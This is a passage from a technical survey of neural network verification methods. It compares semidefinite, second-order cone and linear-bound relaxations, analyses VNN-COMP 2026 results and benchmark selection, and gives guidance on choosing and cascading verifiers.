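In these results, adding 10% of the product cuts certified no additional images on either digit network and made the layer-wise SDP 7 and 13 times slower, respectively. Boyer and colleagues nevertheless write that product cuts improve the certification rate.

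The single program attaches a variable to each rival class, equal to 1 for the class with the worst margin and 0 for the others, and minimises the correct class's score minus the selected rival's. Relaxing these variables lets the solver mix several rivals, so the bound can be looser than the worst of the bounds computed separately for each rival. On the 9 × 100 network, the single program was slower and certified fewer images than the layer-wise SDP. Boyer and colleagues attribute the lower count to removing stable active neurons. On the 9 × 200 network, it certified 15 more images, probably because a single program leaves room for more of the product cuts (60%).

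The single program is most useful when there are many classes. On the one image tested from a 100-class dataset, it took 35 minutes, while the layer-wise method took 20 hours because it had to solve 99 separate programs. In another test, on 5 to 67 classes from several merged datasets, runtime grew steeply with the number of classes only for the separate programs.

The 100-class result is modest because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly and the radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. The study uses α,β-CROWN only to supply intermediate bounds, so it doesn't show whether branching would have certified the same images in seconds.

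### Between the linear program and the SDP

Maleki and colleagues tested their second-order cone program (SOCP) in October 2026 on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. At ε = 0.1, a linear relaxation certified 12.3% of images, the SOCP 52.3% and the SDP 86.2%, while PGD attacks set an upper limit of 90.0%. The SOCP took 19 seconds per image and the SDP 5.5 hours on the same six-core CPU. The SOCP achieved more than half of the SDP's gain over the linear relaxation with a small, well-chosen subset of the products. Its baseline setting keeps at most 32 products per hidden layer, whereas the SDP's matrix for this network has about 826,000 distinct entries.

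On two convolutional networks, the SOCP also certified many more images than the linear relaxation. The certified share rose from 0% to 86.7% on digits at ε = 0.01, and from 2.0% to 41.0% on colour images at ε = 0.001. The linear baseline is Wong and Kolter's relaxation, probably in its fast form, which can be much looser than a linear program solved to its optimum, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

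The SOCP certified 60% of images at ε = 0.1 on a digit classifier with two hidden layers and standard training, but this result needs an independent check. Salman and colleagues' network with standard training and two hidden layers of 100 neurons had a PGD error of 53% at ε = 0.05. The networks differ, but it would be unusual for a network with standard training to be robust on 60% of images at ε = 0.1.

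On convolutional networks trained for certification, the SOCP's certified accuracy ranged from 0.3 points below α,β-CROWN's to 2.7 points above it over 14 combinations of network and radius. Both verifiers were often within a point or two of the PGD limit, which left little room for a difference. The SOCP took 43 seconds per image on digits and α,β-CROWN took 40, but on colour images the SOCP took 305 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 120.

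Doubly nonnegative relaxations tighten the SDP. They split each neuron's input z into a positive part r and a negative part n = r − z, both nonnegative. The product of any two such parts is then also nonnegative, and the relaxation requires this of every entry in its matrix. The SDP solution that gave 2.76 on the two-neuron network violates this constraint. Its negative parts are 0.181 − x₂/2 and 0.181 + x₂/2, where x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so their average product is 0.181² − 0.25, or about −0.22.

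*(DNN)²* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested this relaxation on random networks small enough for an exact solver. On 100 networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10 neurons, the relaxation matched the exact optimum in 95% of cases. The SDP became looser as networks grew wider or deeper, but the doubly nonnegative program was exact in all but two instances.

Replacing the n × n matrix in the semidefinite program (SDP) with the product of an n × 2 matrix and its transpose reduces the computation needed to solve it. The smaller problem isn't convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, which isn't a valid bound. In tests, the solver found the global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. Confirming that a solution is global currently requires solving another SDP as large as the original, so the method doesn't yet reduce the computation needed for a certified bound.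 The tests include no image classifier, and nobody knows whether the relaxation stays this tight on large trained networks.

### Semidefinite tightness for ℓ2 perturbations

Ordinary bound propagation is at its weakest when the input set is an ℓ2 ball, because it builds its ReLU lines for the enclosing box. Take r₁ = max(x₁, 0) and r₂ = max(x₂, 0), with (x₁, x₂) anywhere in a disc of radius 1. The largest value of r₁ + r₂ is √2, or 1.414. Each input alone ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper lines give

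r₁ + r₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,

which reaches 1.707 on the disc. SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the slopes but uses a semidefinite argument to lower the constant from 1 to 0.707. The bound is then exact. For n neurons in the same position the constant falls from n/2 to √n/2, and each layer needs only one extra parameter to tune.

But a weight matrix turns the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in another ellipsoid aligned with the axes. For example, if x lies in the unit ball, z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂ never differ by more than 0.2, but the aligned ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1.414, which allows a difference of up to 2. In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues removed this looseness with affine-image SDP-CROWN, which keeps the tilted shape and tunes the slopes for it.

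The table shows certified accuracy in percent from the 2026 tests, with seconds per image in brackets. The branching runs had a limit of 150 seconds per problem. Training gave the first four networks small Lipschitz constants, but not the last five.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN with branching | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
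| Digits, fully connected, 1.0 | 1.5 (1.4) | 39 (49) | 32.5 (1.9) | 44 (2.1) | 49.5 (8.4) | 50.5 |
| Digits, ConvLarge, 0.3 | 0 (8.2) | 0 (150) | 79.5 (33) | 82.5 (5.1) | 82.5 (7.4) | 84 |
| Colour, CNN-B, 24/255 | 0 (3.2) | 3 (143) | 49.5 (9.0) | 52.5 (6.7) | 58 (11) | 59.5 |
| Colour, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5 (11) | 6 (139) | 63.5 (39) | 66.5 (7.7) | 70.5 (14) | 72.5 |
| Digits, standard training, 0.15 | 3 (2.3) | 29.5 (109) | 42 (8.4) | 69 (10) | 86.5 (27) | 98 |
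| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0 (2.5) | 2.5 (147) | 33 (7.8) | 90.5 (4.4) | 96.5 (7.0) | 98.5 |
| Colour, standard training, 8/255 | 5 (2.3) | 24 (105) | 34.5 (7.4) | 51.5 (21) | 61.5 (40) | 75.5 |
| Colour, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5 (2.5) | 12.5 (122) | 9 (8.0) | 39.5 (25) | 49 (49) | 63.5 |
| Colour, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5 (2.5) | 12.5 (118) | 14.5 (7.3) | 37.5 (21) | 42 (43) | 53 |

SDP-CROWN did well on networks with small Lipschitz constants, including the colour version of ConvLarge, which has 65,000 neurons. It lost much of its advantage on the others, and on CNN-A-Adv it did worse than β-CROWN. The affine-image method without branching beat every earlier verifier on all five of those networks, by 17 to 57.5 points.

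It is less clear how close SDP-CROWN comes to a full SDP. In 2025 both ran on only one network, the fully connected digit classifier, where the full SDP certified 53% of 200 images in 0.3 hours each and SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each. That is a large gap for a method presented as approaching SDP tightness. But the 2026 paper measured a PGD upper limit on certified accuracy of 50.5% for that network at the same radius, which is below the full SDP's figure. If both papers used the same weights and images, at least five of the full SDP's certificates were false. An undocumented change in the setup could also explain the discrepancy.

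### A tighter relaxation or more cases

Developers of these methods disagree about how a verifier should use its time. Wang and colleagues argue for using bounds that are quick to compute on a very large number of cases. Zhang and colleagues answer that branching takes exponential time in the worst case and that a tight enough relaxation needs no branching. Boyer and colleagues object that weak bounds lead to excessive branching.

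For box perturbations, the measured evidence favours bounds that are quick to compute. Three branch-and-bound verifiers for colour-image classifiers can be compared directly because they use the same rule for choosing which neuron to split. On the base network, A.set, a GPU solver for a relaxation tighter than the triangle, examined 12,005 cases per property and took 382 seconds, while β-CROWN examined 509,609 and took 226 seconds. On the wide network, A.set needed about a hundredth as many cases as β-CROWN but took 166 seconds, compared with 118. α-CROWN was slowest on both networks, so the relaxation that is quickest to compute doesn't always give the fastest verifier.

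The margin between A.set and β-CROWN is small. An A.set implementation 1.7 times faster would match β-CROWN on the base network, and the times come from different papers, possibly on different hardware. The splitting rule also affects speed, and a better one cut β-CROWN's time on the base network from 226 seconds to 118.

Branching barely helps when hundreds of unstable neurons each add a little slack to the bound. On the base network, β-CROWN processed about 2,250 cases a second, so a 150-second limit allows about 340,000 cases, enough for a complete tree that splits about 17 neurons on every path. Branching can therefore succeed within that limit if fixing 17 well-chosen neurons makes the bound positive. On the deep colour network in the same benchmark, it needed only 205 cases on average.

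The ℓ2 results are the best evidence that tighter relaxations help, and ConvLarge on digits is the clearest case. β-CROWN used its full 150 seconds on every image and certified none, while the affine-image bound certified 82.5% in 5 seconds without any splitting. The linear relaxation is loose here because it treats the ℓ2 ball as a box, which loosens the bounds at every layer. Box perturbations don't cause this loss at the input, so the linear relaxation starts with much tighter bounds.

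Larger radii also create more unstable neurons. Maleki and colleagues verified two digit classifiers, both trained at ε = 0.1, at ε = 0.15, where α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte GPU. Their SOCP finished and certified 8.0% and 7.3% of images, while PGD attacks put the upper limits at 32% and 34%. This is weaker evidence for a fixed relaxation than it seems, because α,β-CROWN computes its incomplete bounds before it starts branching, and the paper counts the whole run as missing.

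The choice also depends on network size and the time budget. With a second or two per image, only plain bound propagation finishes on most of these networks. With ten seconds to a few minutes, β-CROWN gave the best results for box perturbations, and the affine-image method did for ℓ2 perturbations. Full SDPs need minutes to hours even on networks with about a thousand neurons, so they make sense mainly for small networks. On Maleki and colleagues' classifier with one hidden layer, the SDP came within 4 points of the PGD limit, but it's unclear whether it is the better choice even there, because the study didn't run α,β-CROWN on that network.

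Affine-image SDP-CROWN also combines well with branching. It computes its most demanding term once, for the original problem, and reuses it in every subproblem. Each subproblem also starts from its parent's tuned multipliers, so a few gradient steps are enough. On CNN-A-Adv, branching with ordinary linear bounds certified 12.5% of images, the affine-image bound alone certified 39.5%, and the affine-image bound with branching certified 49%. Branching added roughly 25 seconds per image, about as long as the affine-image bound itself took.

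## What competitions and benchmark studies show

Developers usually run the experiments that compare their own method with others. In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, the organisers run all the tools on shared problems. The competition ranks whole tools, most of which combine an attack, a relaxation and branch and bound, so a tool's rank is only indirect evidence of how tight its relaxation is.

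### How VNN-COMP scores a verifier

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Tool developers and other researchers propose the benchmarks, and the competing teams vote on them. In 2026, the regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances, that at least half the teams voted for. Six more went into an extended track with its own ranking.

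Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines, which the organisers rent and which cost about the same. One has 64 processor threads and no GPU, and the other two have fewer threads and a GPU. The time limits within a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 instances allows about 100 seconds for each. These limits exclude slow relaxations. For example, the interior-point SDP that took Raghunathan and colleagues 25 minutes per image couldn't have finished an instance in that time.

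A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, crash or answer of "unknown" earns nothing. There is no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100, and every other tool scores its points as a percentage of the top tool's, or zero if its points are negative. This gives all benchmarks equal weight, so each of the 12 instances in the smallest one is worth about 90 times as much as each of the 1,080 in the largest.

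Penalties can outweigh a large number of correct answers. On safeNLP, the largest benchmark, NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 instances correctly but got 86 penalties, so it scored zero. Without those penalties, it would have scored 89 on the benchmark and finished the competition in third place instead of fourth, just ahead of PyRAT.

The regular track in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* had a maximum score of 2,400. Several tools use star sets, which generalise zonotopes by adding linear constraints on the error terms.

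| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Main source of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | Linear bounds |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | Zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | Linear bounds |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | Star sets |
| CORA | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 | Zonotopes |
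| Bright | 1,001 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | Linear bounds |
| n2v | 985 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | Star sets, zonotopes |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | Linear bounds, no branching |
| ACT | 650 | 799 | 759 | 10 | Abstract bounds with branching |
| nnenum | 489 | 683 | 695 | 58 | Star sets |
| SobolBox | 451 | 204 | 355 | 2 | Sampling |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 | Intervals |

Counterexamples come mostly from attacks, so the number of proofs is more useful for judging bounds. The top two tools both use linear bound propagation and branch and bound on a GPU. No team mentions a semidefinite relaxation in its tool description, so the competition provides no evidence about such relaxations.

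Implementation also affects the ranking. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and it finished within 3% of α,β-CROWN. It combines mostly known techniques, so its high rank comes more from engineering than from a new relaxation. The choice of benchmarks may also favour some tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and those seven account for 731 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs.

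### A verifier without branching

SuperSimple is the closest thing in the competition to a test of incomplete verification. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them solves the instance. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a baseline to see how many instances a non-expert could solve with simple techniques and modest hardware, and which benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish between modern tools.

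SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The table covers the 16 benchmarks for which the organisers published SuperSimple results.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (images, three training methods) | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shift (sheared digits) | 72 | 53 | 64 |
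| SoundnessBench | 60 | 11 | 14 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 100 | 31 | 50 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| Relusplitter | 120 | 28 | 96 |
| Power grid control | 69 | 17 | 62 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 14 | 59 |
| NN4Sys (database and video systems) | 194 | 26 | 194 |
| Yolo (object detection) | 72 | 8 | 66 |
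| Cersyve (safety certificates) | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Certified training | 60 | 0 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 0 | 139 |

α,β-CROWN settled every instance on nine of these benchmarks, so for those nine the last column gives the number of properties that actually hold. SuperSimple proved 487 of the 1,147, or 42%. The share ranges from 99% for malware classification, where several other tools also proved nearly everything, down to zero on Cersyve.

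The safeNLP result is the most informative about relaxations. The benchmark's networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so every method starts from exact intermediate bounds, and α-CROWN with enough steps reaches the optimum of the triangle linear program. SuperSimple and n2v each proved 161 properties. The approximate star sets in n2v probably amount to the same triangle relaxation, so both tools seem to have reached the limit of single-neuron relaxations. The other 257 true properties need branching or constraints beyond the triangle relaxation.

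ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input box into smaller boxes works well. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for each of the first 45 instances, and SuperSimple proved none of them. Agate splits the input and proved 85 properties to SuperSimple's 54, even though it uses interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation in the competition. But it took 97, 51 and 38 seconds on three instances that α,β-CROWN settled in under two seconds each.

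SuperSimple's 31 proofs on SAT ReLU are probably invalid. Each clause in the benchmark's logic formulas has three literals (variables or their negations). The usual encoding gives each clause one ReLU, max(1 − s, 0), where s is the sum of the three literals' values, and the clause counts as satisfied if s is at least 1. If every variable is ½, s is 1.5 in every clause, so the formula counts as satisfied.

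The network rules out such inputs with a second output, which is 0 when all the variables are 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. But the triangle's upper line joins the two ends of a ReLU's range, so the relaxation also allows this output to be 0 at ½. So no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can refute any of these formulas. Such a method's lower bound on the second output is 0 in theory, but rounding could make it slightly positive, which would look like a proof. This error might explain SuperSimple's 14 penalties, all from this benchmark, although the organisers count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. Without SAT ReLU, SuperSimple's share on the fully settled benchmarks is still 42%.

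The totals also combine the method's limits with those of the software and hardware. SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU, whereas α,β-CROWN had one. The results don't show whether SuperSimple failed because its bound was loose or because it ran out of time or memory. Kaulen says SuperSimple entered every benchmark, but the organisers count 17, and they leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. α,β-CROWN made 375 of its proofs on the eight benchmarks with no SuperSimple results. On the other 16, SuperSimple proved 34% as many properties as α,β-CROWN, compared with 27% overall.

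### Why a zero may come from the choice of instances

The zeros on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are largely the result of filtering, since the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could verify.

The choice of test images can greatly change how two verifiers compare. Suppose a network has 1,000 test images, of which CROWN certifies 500, an attack breaks 300, and 200 remain undecided. If a branching verifier certifies the same 500 plus 130 of the undecided images, it certifies 630 in total, and CROWN certifies 79% as many. On a benchmark that keeps only the 200 undecided images, the branching verifier certifies 130 and CROWN certifies none.

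Filtering doesn't fully explain SuperSimple's zeros, because SuperSimple also ran α-CROWN, which the proposers didn't use to remove images. Its attack found the same 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 as α,β-CROWN, so it could load and run the networks. Either the tuned slopes weren't enough to verify any of the remaining images or the tuning didn't finish. The second explanation is plausible because SuperSimple had about 100 seconds per image and no GPU, and Kern and colleagues found that tuning can be slow on a CPU.

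The filter also hides weaknesses in other tools, because it removes images that CROWN certifies but a zonotope verifier might not.

For the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN first attempted all 10,000 test images on each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Kaulen then drew ten images per network based on running time.

| α,β-CROWN's running time | Images drawn per network |
|---|---|
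| Up to 10 seconds | 2 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 |
| Timed out | 3 |

Timeouts make up 30% of this benchmark but only 5% of the 60,000 original problems. Easy images are probably under-represented to a similar degree, since a much shorter time limit hardly changed Kaulen and colleagues' results on similar networks. This selection suits a benchmark meant to measure progress in complete verification, but it makes SuperSimple's zero a poor guide to how many ordinary test images α-CROWN can certify. It also puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because it favours images that were hard for that tool in particular. α,β-CROWN still came first with 27 proofs, ahead of Vibecheck with 22.

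### Proofs that nobody can check

On the benchmark of vision transformers (ViT), a type of image classifier, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, α,β-CROWN for 123, Vibecheck for 111 and PyRAT for 70. The organisers could penalise a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's proposers had already removed every image that a strong PGD attack could break, along with those that CROWN-type bounds could verify, and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers.

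ACT's other results give reason to doubt its proofs. It proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. On the distribution-shift benchmark, eight of the 72 properties are false, and ACT was penalized on seven of them, either for claiming a proof or for returning a counterexample that failed the check. Marabou also produced unsound transformer proofs in 2023. None of this shows that ACT's proofs are false, and a better relaxation for transformers could also explain them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, notes that even leading verifiers sometimes return different answers for the same instance.

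The unchecked proofs affected other tools' scores too, since ACT set the maximum for the benchmark. If the organisers had left ACT out, α,β-CROWN's score on ViT would have risen from 61.5 to 100 and Vibecheck's from 55.5 to 90. The overall ranking would have stayed the same.

Some tools also count unsound results as proofs. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs and reports a proof if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has an option for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the published counts don't show how many of its proofs rely on that option. A comparison of relaxations should leave out both kinds of result.

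### Changes from 2025 to 2026

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the regular track had 16 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. All seven returned in 2026. The table gives each tool's number of proofs and its score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Tool | Score 2025 | Score 2026 | Proofs 2025 | Proofs 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 98% | 98% | 1,493 | 1,982 |
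| NeuralSAT | 89% | 72% | 1,382 | 1,639 |
| PyRAT | 77% | 76% | 1,074 | 1,586 |
| CORA | 62% | 44% | 926 | 878 |
| NNV | 50% | 48% | 747 | 1,028 |
| nnenum | 46% | 20% | 810 | 683 |
| SobolBox | 37% | 19% | 1,122 | 204 |

α,β-CROWN won both years by similar standards, but its extra 489 proofs don't measure technical progress, because the set of benchmarks grew by half. Networks and properties have been getting harder as well. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that both grew in size and complexity every year from 2020 to 2022. The organisers have suggested adding benchmarks designed to track progress from one year to the next. Without them, a tool can improve and still lose ground in the scores, which depend on the best competitor.

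PyRAT proved 48% more properties in 2026, but it had also moved from a CPU machine to one with a GPU. In 2025, SobolBox reported the third-highest number of proofs, ahead of PyRAT, but it relied on sampling, so its results were not sound proofs as PyRAT's were. When the organisers rescored the 2025 results with a small tolerance for counterexamples, SobolBox's penalties rose from 55 to 437, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

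The 2025 and 2026 organisers both concluded that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The results support this for problems with time limits of a few minutes at most. They don't show that linear bounds would win with an hour per instance or without branching.

### How much verifiers complement each other

König and colleagues tested whether verifiers solve the same problems, which competition scores don't show. They ran eight complete verifiers, five for CPUs and three for GPUs, with default settings on 79 classifiers of digits and colour images. They used 100 images per network and nine perturbation radii from 0.004 to 0.04, and allowed up to an hour per problem. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

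They measured what each verifier adds to the others by its marginal contribution,

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

where s is the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set solves. If two tools solve the same ten instances and nothing else, each has a marginal contribution of 0, although dropping both would lose all ten. The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging a verifier's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the set. In this example it gives each tool 5.

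The table shows the results for the GPU verifiers at a radius of 0.012, with 2,500 problems per dataset. All the networks use ReLUs.

| Verifier | Digits: solved | Marginal | Shapley | Colour images: solved | Marginal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

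β-CROWN solved the most digit problems, but the other two tools together solved every one of them. MN-BaB, which adds multi-neuron constraints to branch and bound, solved 18 that neither of the others could. On colour images BaDNB came first, and 250 of its solutions were unique. König and colleagues conclude that no single verifier dominates.

All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on digits came from unsupported network structures or other technical errors. β-CROWN had 251 such failures and only two timeouts. Much of the difference on digits therefore reflects which files each program could process, so the result is less relevant to comparing relaxations.

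The colour-image results depend mostly on finding counterexamples, because 2,262 of the 2,364 problems that at least one GPU tool solved were false properties. König and colleagues also counted proofs alone, after cutting the GPU tools' time limit to allow for the higher price of their hardware. On colour images, BaDNB proved 86 properties, β-CROWN 61 and MN-BaB 16. BaDNB's lead was only 25 proofs, compared with about 500 in problems solved. On digits, where most of the properties hold, β-CROWN proved 2,143, MN-BaB 2,025 and BaDNB 1,072.

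The price adjustment itself had little effect. A GPU machine cost about 47 times as much per hour as a comparable CPU machine, so the GPU tools got about 77 seconds per problem instead of an hour. β-CROWN's total on digits fell only from 2,247 to 2,245, so the longer time limit made almost no difference for most of these problems.

Software problems seem less likely to explain some differences between the CPU tools. As the radius grew, Marabou, which uses a logic solver, solved more digit problems that no other CPU tool could. It solved 784 such problems over all nine radii, although VeriNet and nnenum each solved over 5,000 more problems than Marabou in total. A study at a single small radius would have missed most of Marabou's unique solutions. Pairing tools helped only modestly. With half an hour each, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 digit problems at a radius of 0.012, compared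 with 1,799 for VeriNet alone with a full hour.

König and colleagues also applied their measures to the 2022 competition results, where β-CROWN solved nearly everything that the other GPU tools did. But among all the tools, Marabou solved 36 problems on convolutional and residual networks that no other tool could, compared with 15 for β-CROWN, although β-CROWN solved 312 in total and Marabou 122. König and colleagues attribute β-CROWN's stronger dominance among the GPU tools mainly to the competition's smaller set of networks, with 17 for image robustness compared with 79 in their own study. The developers' tuning could also have contributed, because it might let a tool handle networks that it would fail on with default settings.

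All eight tools are complete verifiers, so the study measures relaxations only in combination with branching. It is better evidence about which tools a user could run than about which relaxations give the tightest bounds.

### A ranking of the families

Li and colleagues included incomplete methods directly in their comparison. They built a single open toolbox covering more than 20 verification and training approaches, and used it to produce what they describe as the first large-scale benchmark of certified robustness. They also ranked the deterministic families by tightness and gave the largest image dataset each could handle.

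| Family | Rank (7 = tightest) | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-neuron relaxations | 7 | CIFAR-10 |
| Semidefinite programs | 6 | CIFAR-10 |
| Linear programs | 5 | CIFAR-10 |
| CROWN-type bounds and the Wong–Kolter dual | 4 | TinyImageNet |
| Zonotopes | 3 | TinyImageNet |
| Intervals | 2 | TinyImageNet |
| Products of layer-wise Lipschitz limits | 1 | TinyImageNet |

Li and colleagues state that the tightness order from zonotopes to linear programs holds only when the methods share intermediate bounds. Even then, zonotopes and CROWN have no fixed order, and neither do semidefinite and multi-neuron relaxations. The ranking is therefore a rule of thumb for typical networks, not a proof that some methods are always at least as tight as others.

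Which method ranks last also depends on the network. Li and colleagues note that Lipschitz bounds can be tight on networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants.

The dataset column is out of date for tools that use branch and bound. Li and colleagues put the limit for these tools at CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties on TinyImageNet and all 18 properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights and about 150,000 input values. Some of the VGG-16 properties change only a single pixel, which makes them far easier to prove than the network's size would suggest.

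## Choosing and combining verifiers for a given job

The choice of verifier depends on how tight each family is, and also on what the bound is for, which norm defines the input set, how many neurons are unstable, how large the gap is between a quick bound and an attack's result, and how much time there is per input. A user knows the purpose and the norm before running anything. On most networks, counting the unstable neurons and measuring the gap takes seconds per image.

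### Choosing a method

A training loss that includes a verified bound should use interval bounds, usually combined with an adversarial loss. Training recomputes the bounds at every gradient step, so they must be quick to compute, and training with tighter relaxations often produces worse networks. A tighter verifier can then certify the trained network.

Linear bounds computed on a GPU are the default inside branch and bound. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that relaxations tighten as the cases shrink, so coarse bounds are enough for tiny cases, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of cases at once. A tighter bound is worth using only if it removes enough cases to offset the extra computation per case.

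*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) turns this condition into a test that the program applies during the search. If a case has a negative lower bound L and each split raises the bound by i on average, a complete search below it has about

2^(1 − L/i) − 1 cases.

With L = −4 and i = 0.5, there are 511 cases. If a tighter method starts from −2.5, there are only 63, so it can take up to eight times as long per case without being slower overall. The table shows mean seconds per property on the three colour-image classifiers from the β-CROWN comparison. The rule is for choosing between a solver for the triangle relaxation and the tighter A.set.

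| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle solver alone | 827 | 534 | 253 |
| A.set alone, 100 steps | 422 | 170 | 227 |
| Rule, A.set with 100 steps | 415 | 163 | 200 |
| Rule, A.set with 600 steps | 360 | 181 | 148 |
| Rule, A.set with 1,650 steps | 463 | 286 | 251 |

Most of the gain came from the tighter relaxation, and the rule added a little by saving time on easy cases. Running A.set for 1,650 steps was slower than running it for 600 on all three networks.

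For a one-off certificate, the next thing to consider is the perturbation norm. Linear bounds suit box perturbations but are loose for ℓ2 balls, even when the linear program is solved to its optimum. On a small convolutional digit classifier trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, Chiu and colleagues found that a linear program with the tightest intermediate bounds certified 10% of images and took 0.6 hours per image. The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds certified 77.5% after a single 0.1-second calculation, and SDP-CROWN certified 81.5% in 12 seconds per image. The product bound is therefore a good first try on such networks, while affine-image SDP-CROWN is the better starting point on others.

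If a CROWN pass leaves no unstable neurons, the margin is a linear function of the input over the whole box, so CROWN's bound is exact and no other verifier is needed. A negative bound then comes with a real counterexample at a corner of the box. With a few dozen unstable neurons, a complete method is sensible, because each split removes one relaxation and the count limits the depth of the search. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programs with α-CROWN's intermediate bounds on smaller networks. With hundreds or thousands of unstable neurons, the count is little help in choosing a verifier.

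The gap to an attack is then a better guide. Let L be α-CROWN's bound on the lowest margin and m the margin that PGD reaches for the same rival. If L is negative and m is positive, a tighter method has to close at least this share of the gap:

−L/(m − L).

On the two-neuron network with a margin of 3 − y, the triangle bound is −0.3 and the true minimum is 0.6, so a verifier must close 33% of the gap between them to certify the input. The SDP closes 60% and succeeds. With a margin of 2.5 − y, a verifier must close 89%, and only the joint relaxation does. The true minimum may be lower than m, in which case the required share is higher.

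When the share is small, the quickest ways to improve the bound slightly are more gradient steps or a short branching run. When it is near one half, the verifier needs constraints that the triangle relaxation lacks, such as cutting planes inside branch and bound, or an SDP if the network is small. When it is close to 1, no relaxation is likely to succeed, and only an exact method or a long search can decide whether the property holds for that input.

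How much of the gap each method closes varies with the network, so these thresholds have to come from a pilot run on a few dozen images. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) presents VeriStress-GT, which generates provably robust networks of adjustable difficulty. These networks can also show where each method starts to fail.

Time per input is the last constraint. A second or two allows only bound propagation, ten seconds allows some branching, and a full SDP needs minutes or hours. But the limit is usually on total time, so a user with an average of 30 seconds per image can spend one second on most images and ten minutes on a few.

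### Cascades

For each input, a cascade runs an attack and then several verifiers from fastest to slowest, stopping as soon as the attack finds a counterexample or a verifier certifies the input. Some competition tools, including SuperSimple, work this way. NNV searches for counterexamples, then tries a loose star-set analysis, a tighter one and finally an exact one.

The attack should run first because it is quick and finds most known counterexamples. On four image benchmarks in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the PGD attack solved every instance with a known counterexample before α,β-CROWN began branching. This result excludes any counterexamples that no tool found.

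In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) prove that an input-wise cascade certifies every input that at least one of its verifiers can certify, so its certified accuracy is at least as high as that of its best verifier. It can be higher because solvers sometimes fail. In one test, a linear program certified 14% of digit images, an SDP certified 22%, and the cascade certified 36%. They attribute the SDP's low figure to inputs on which its solver didn't converge.

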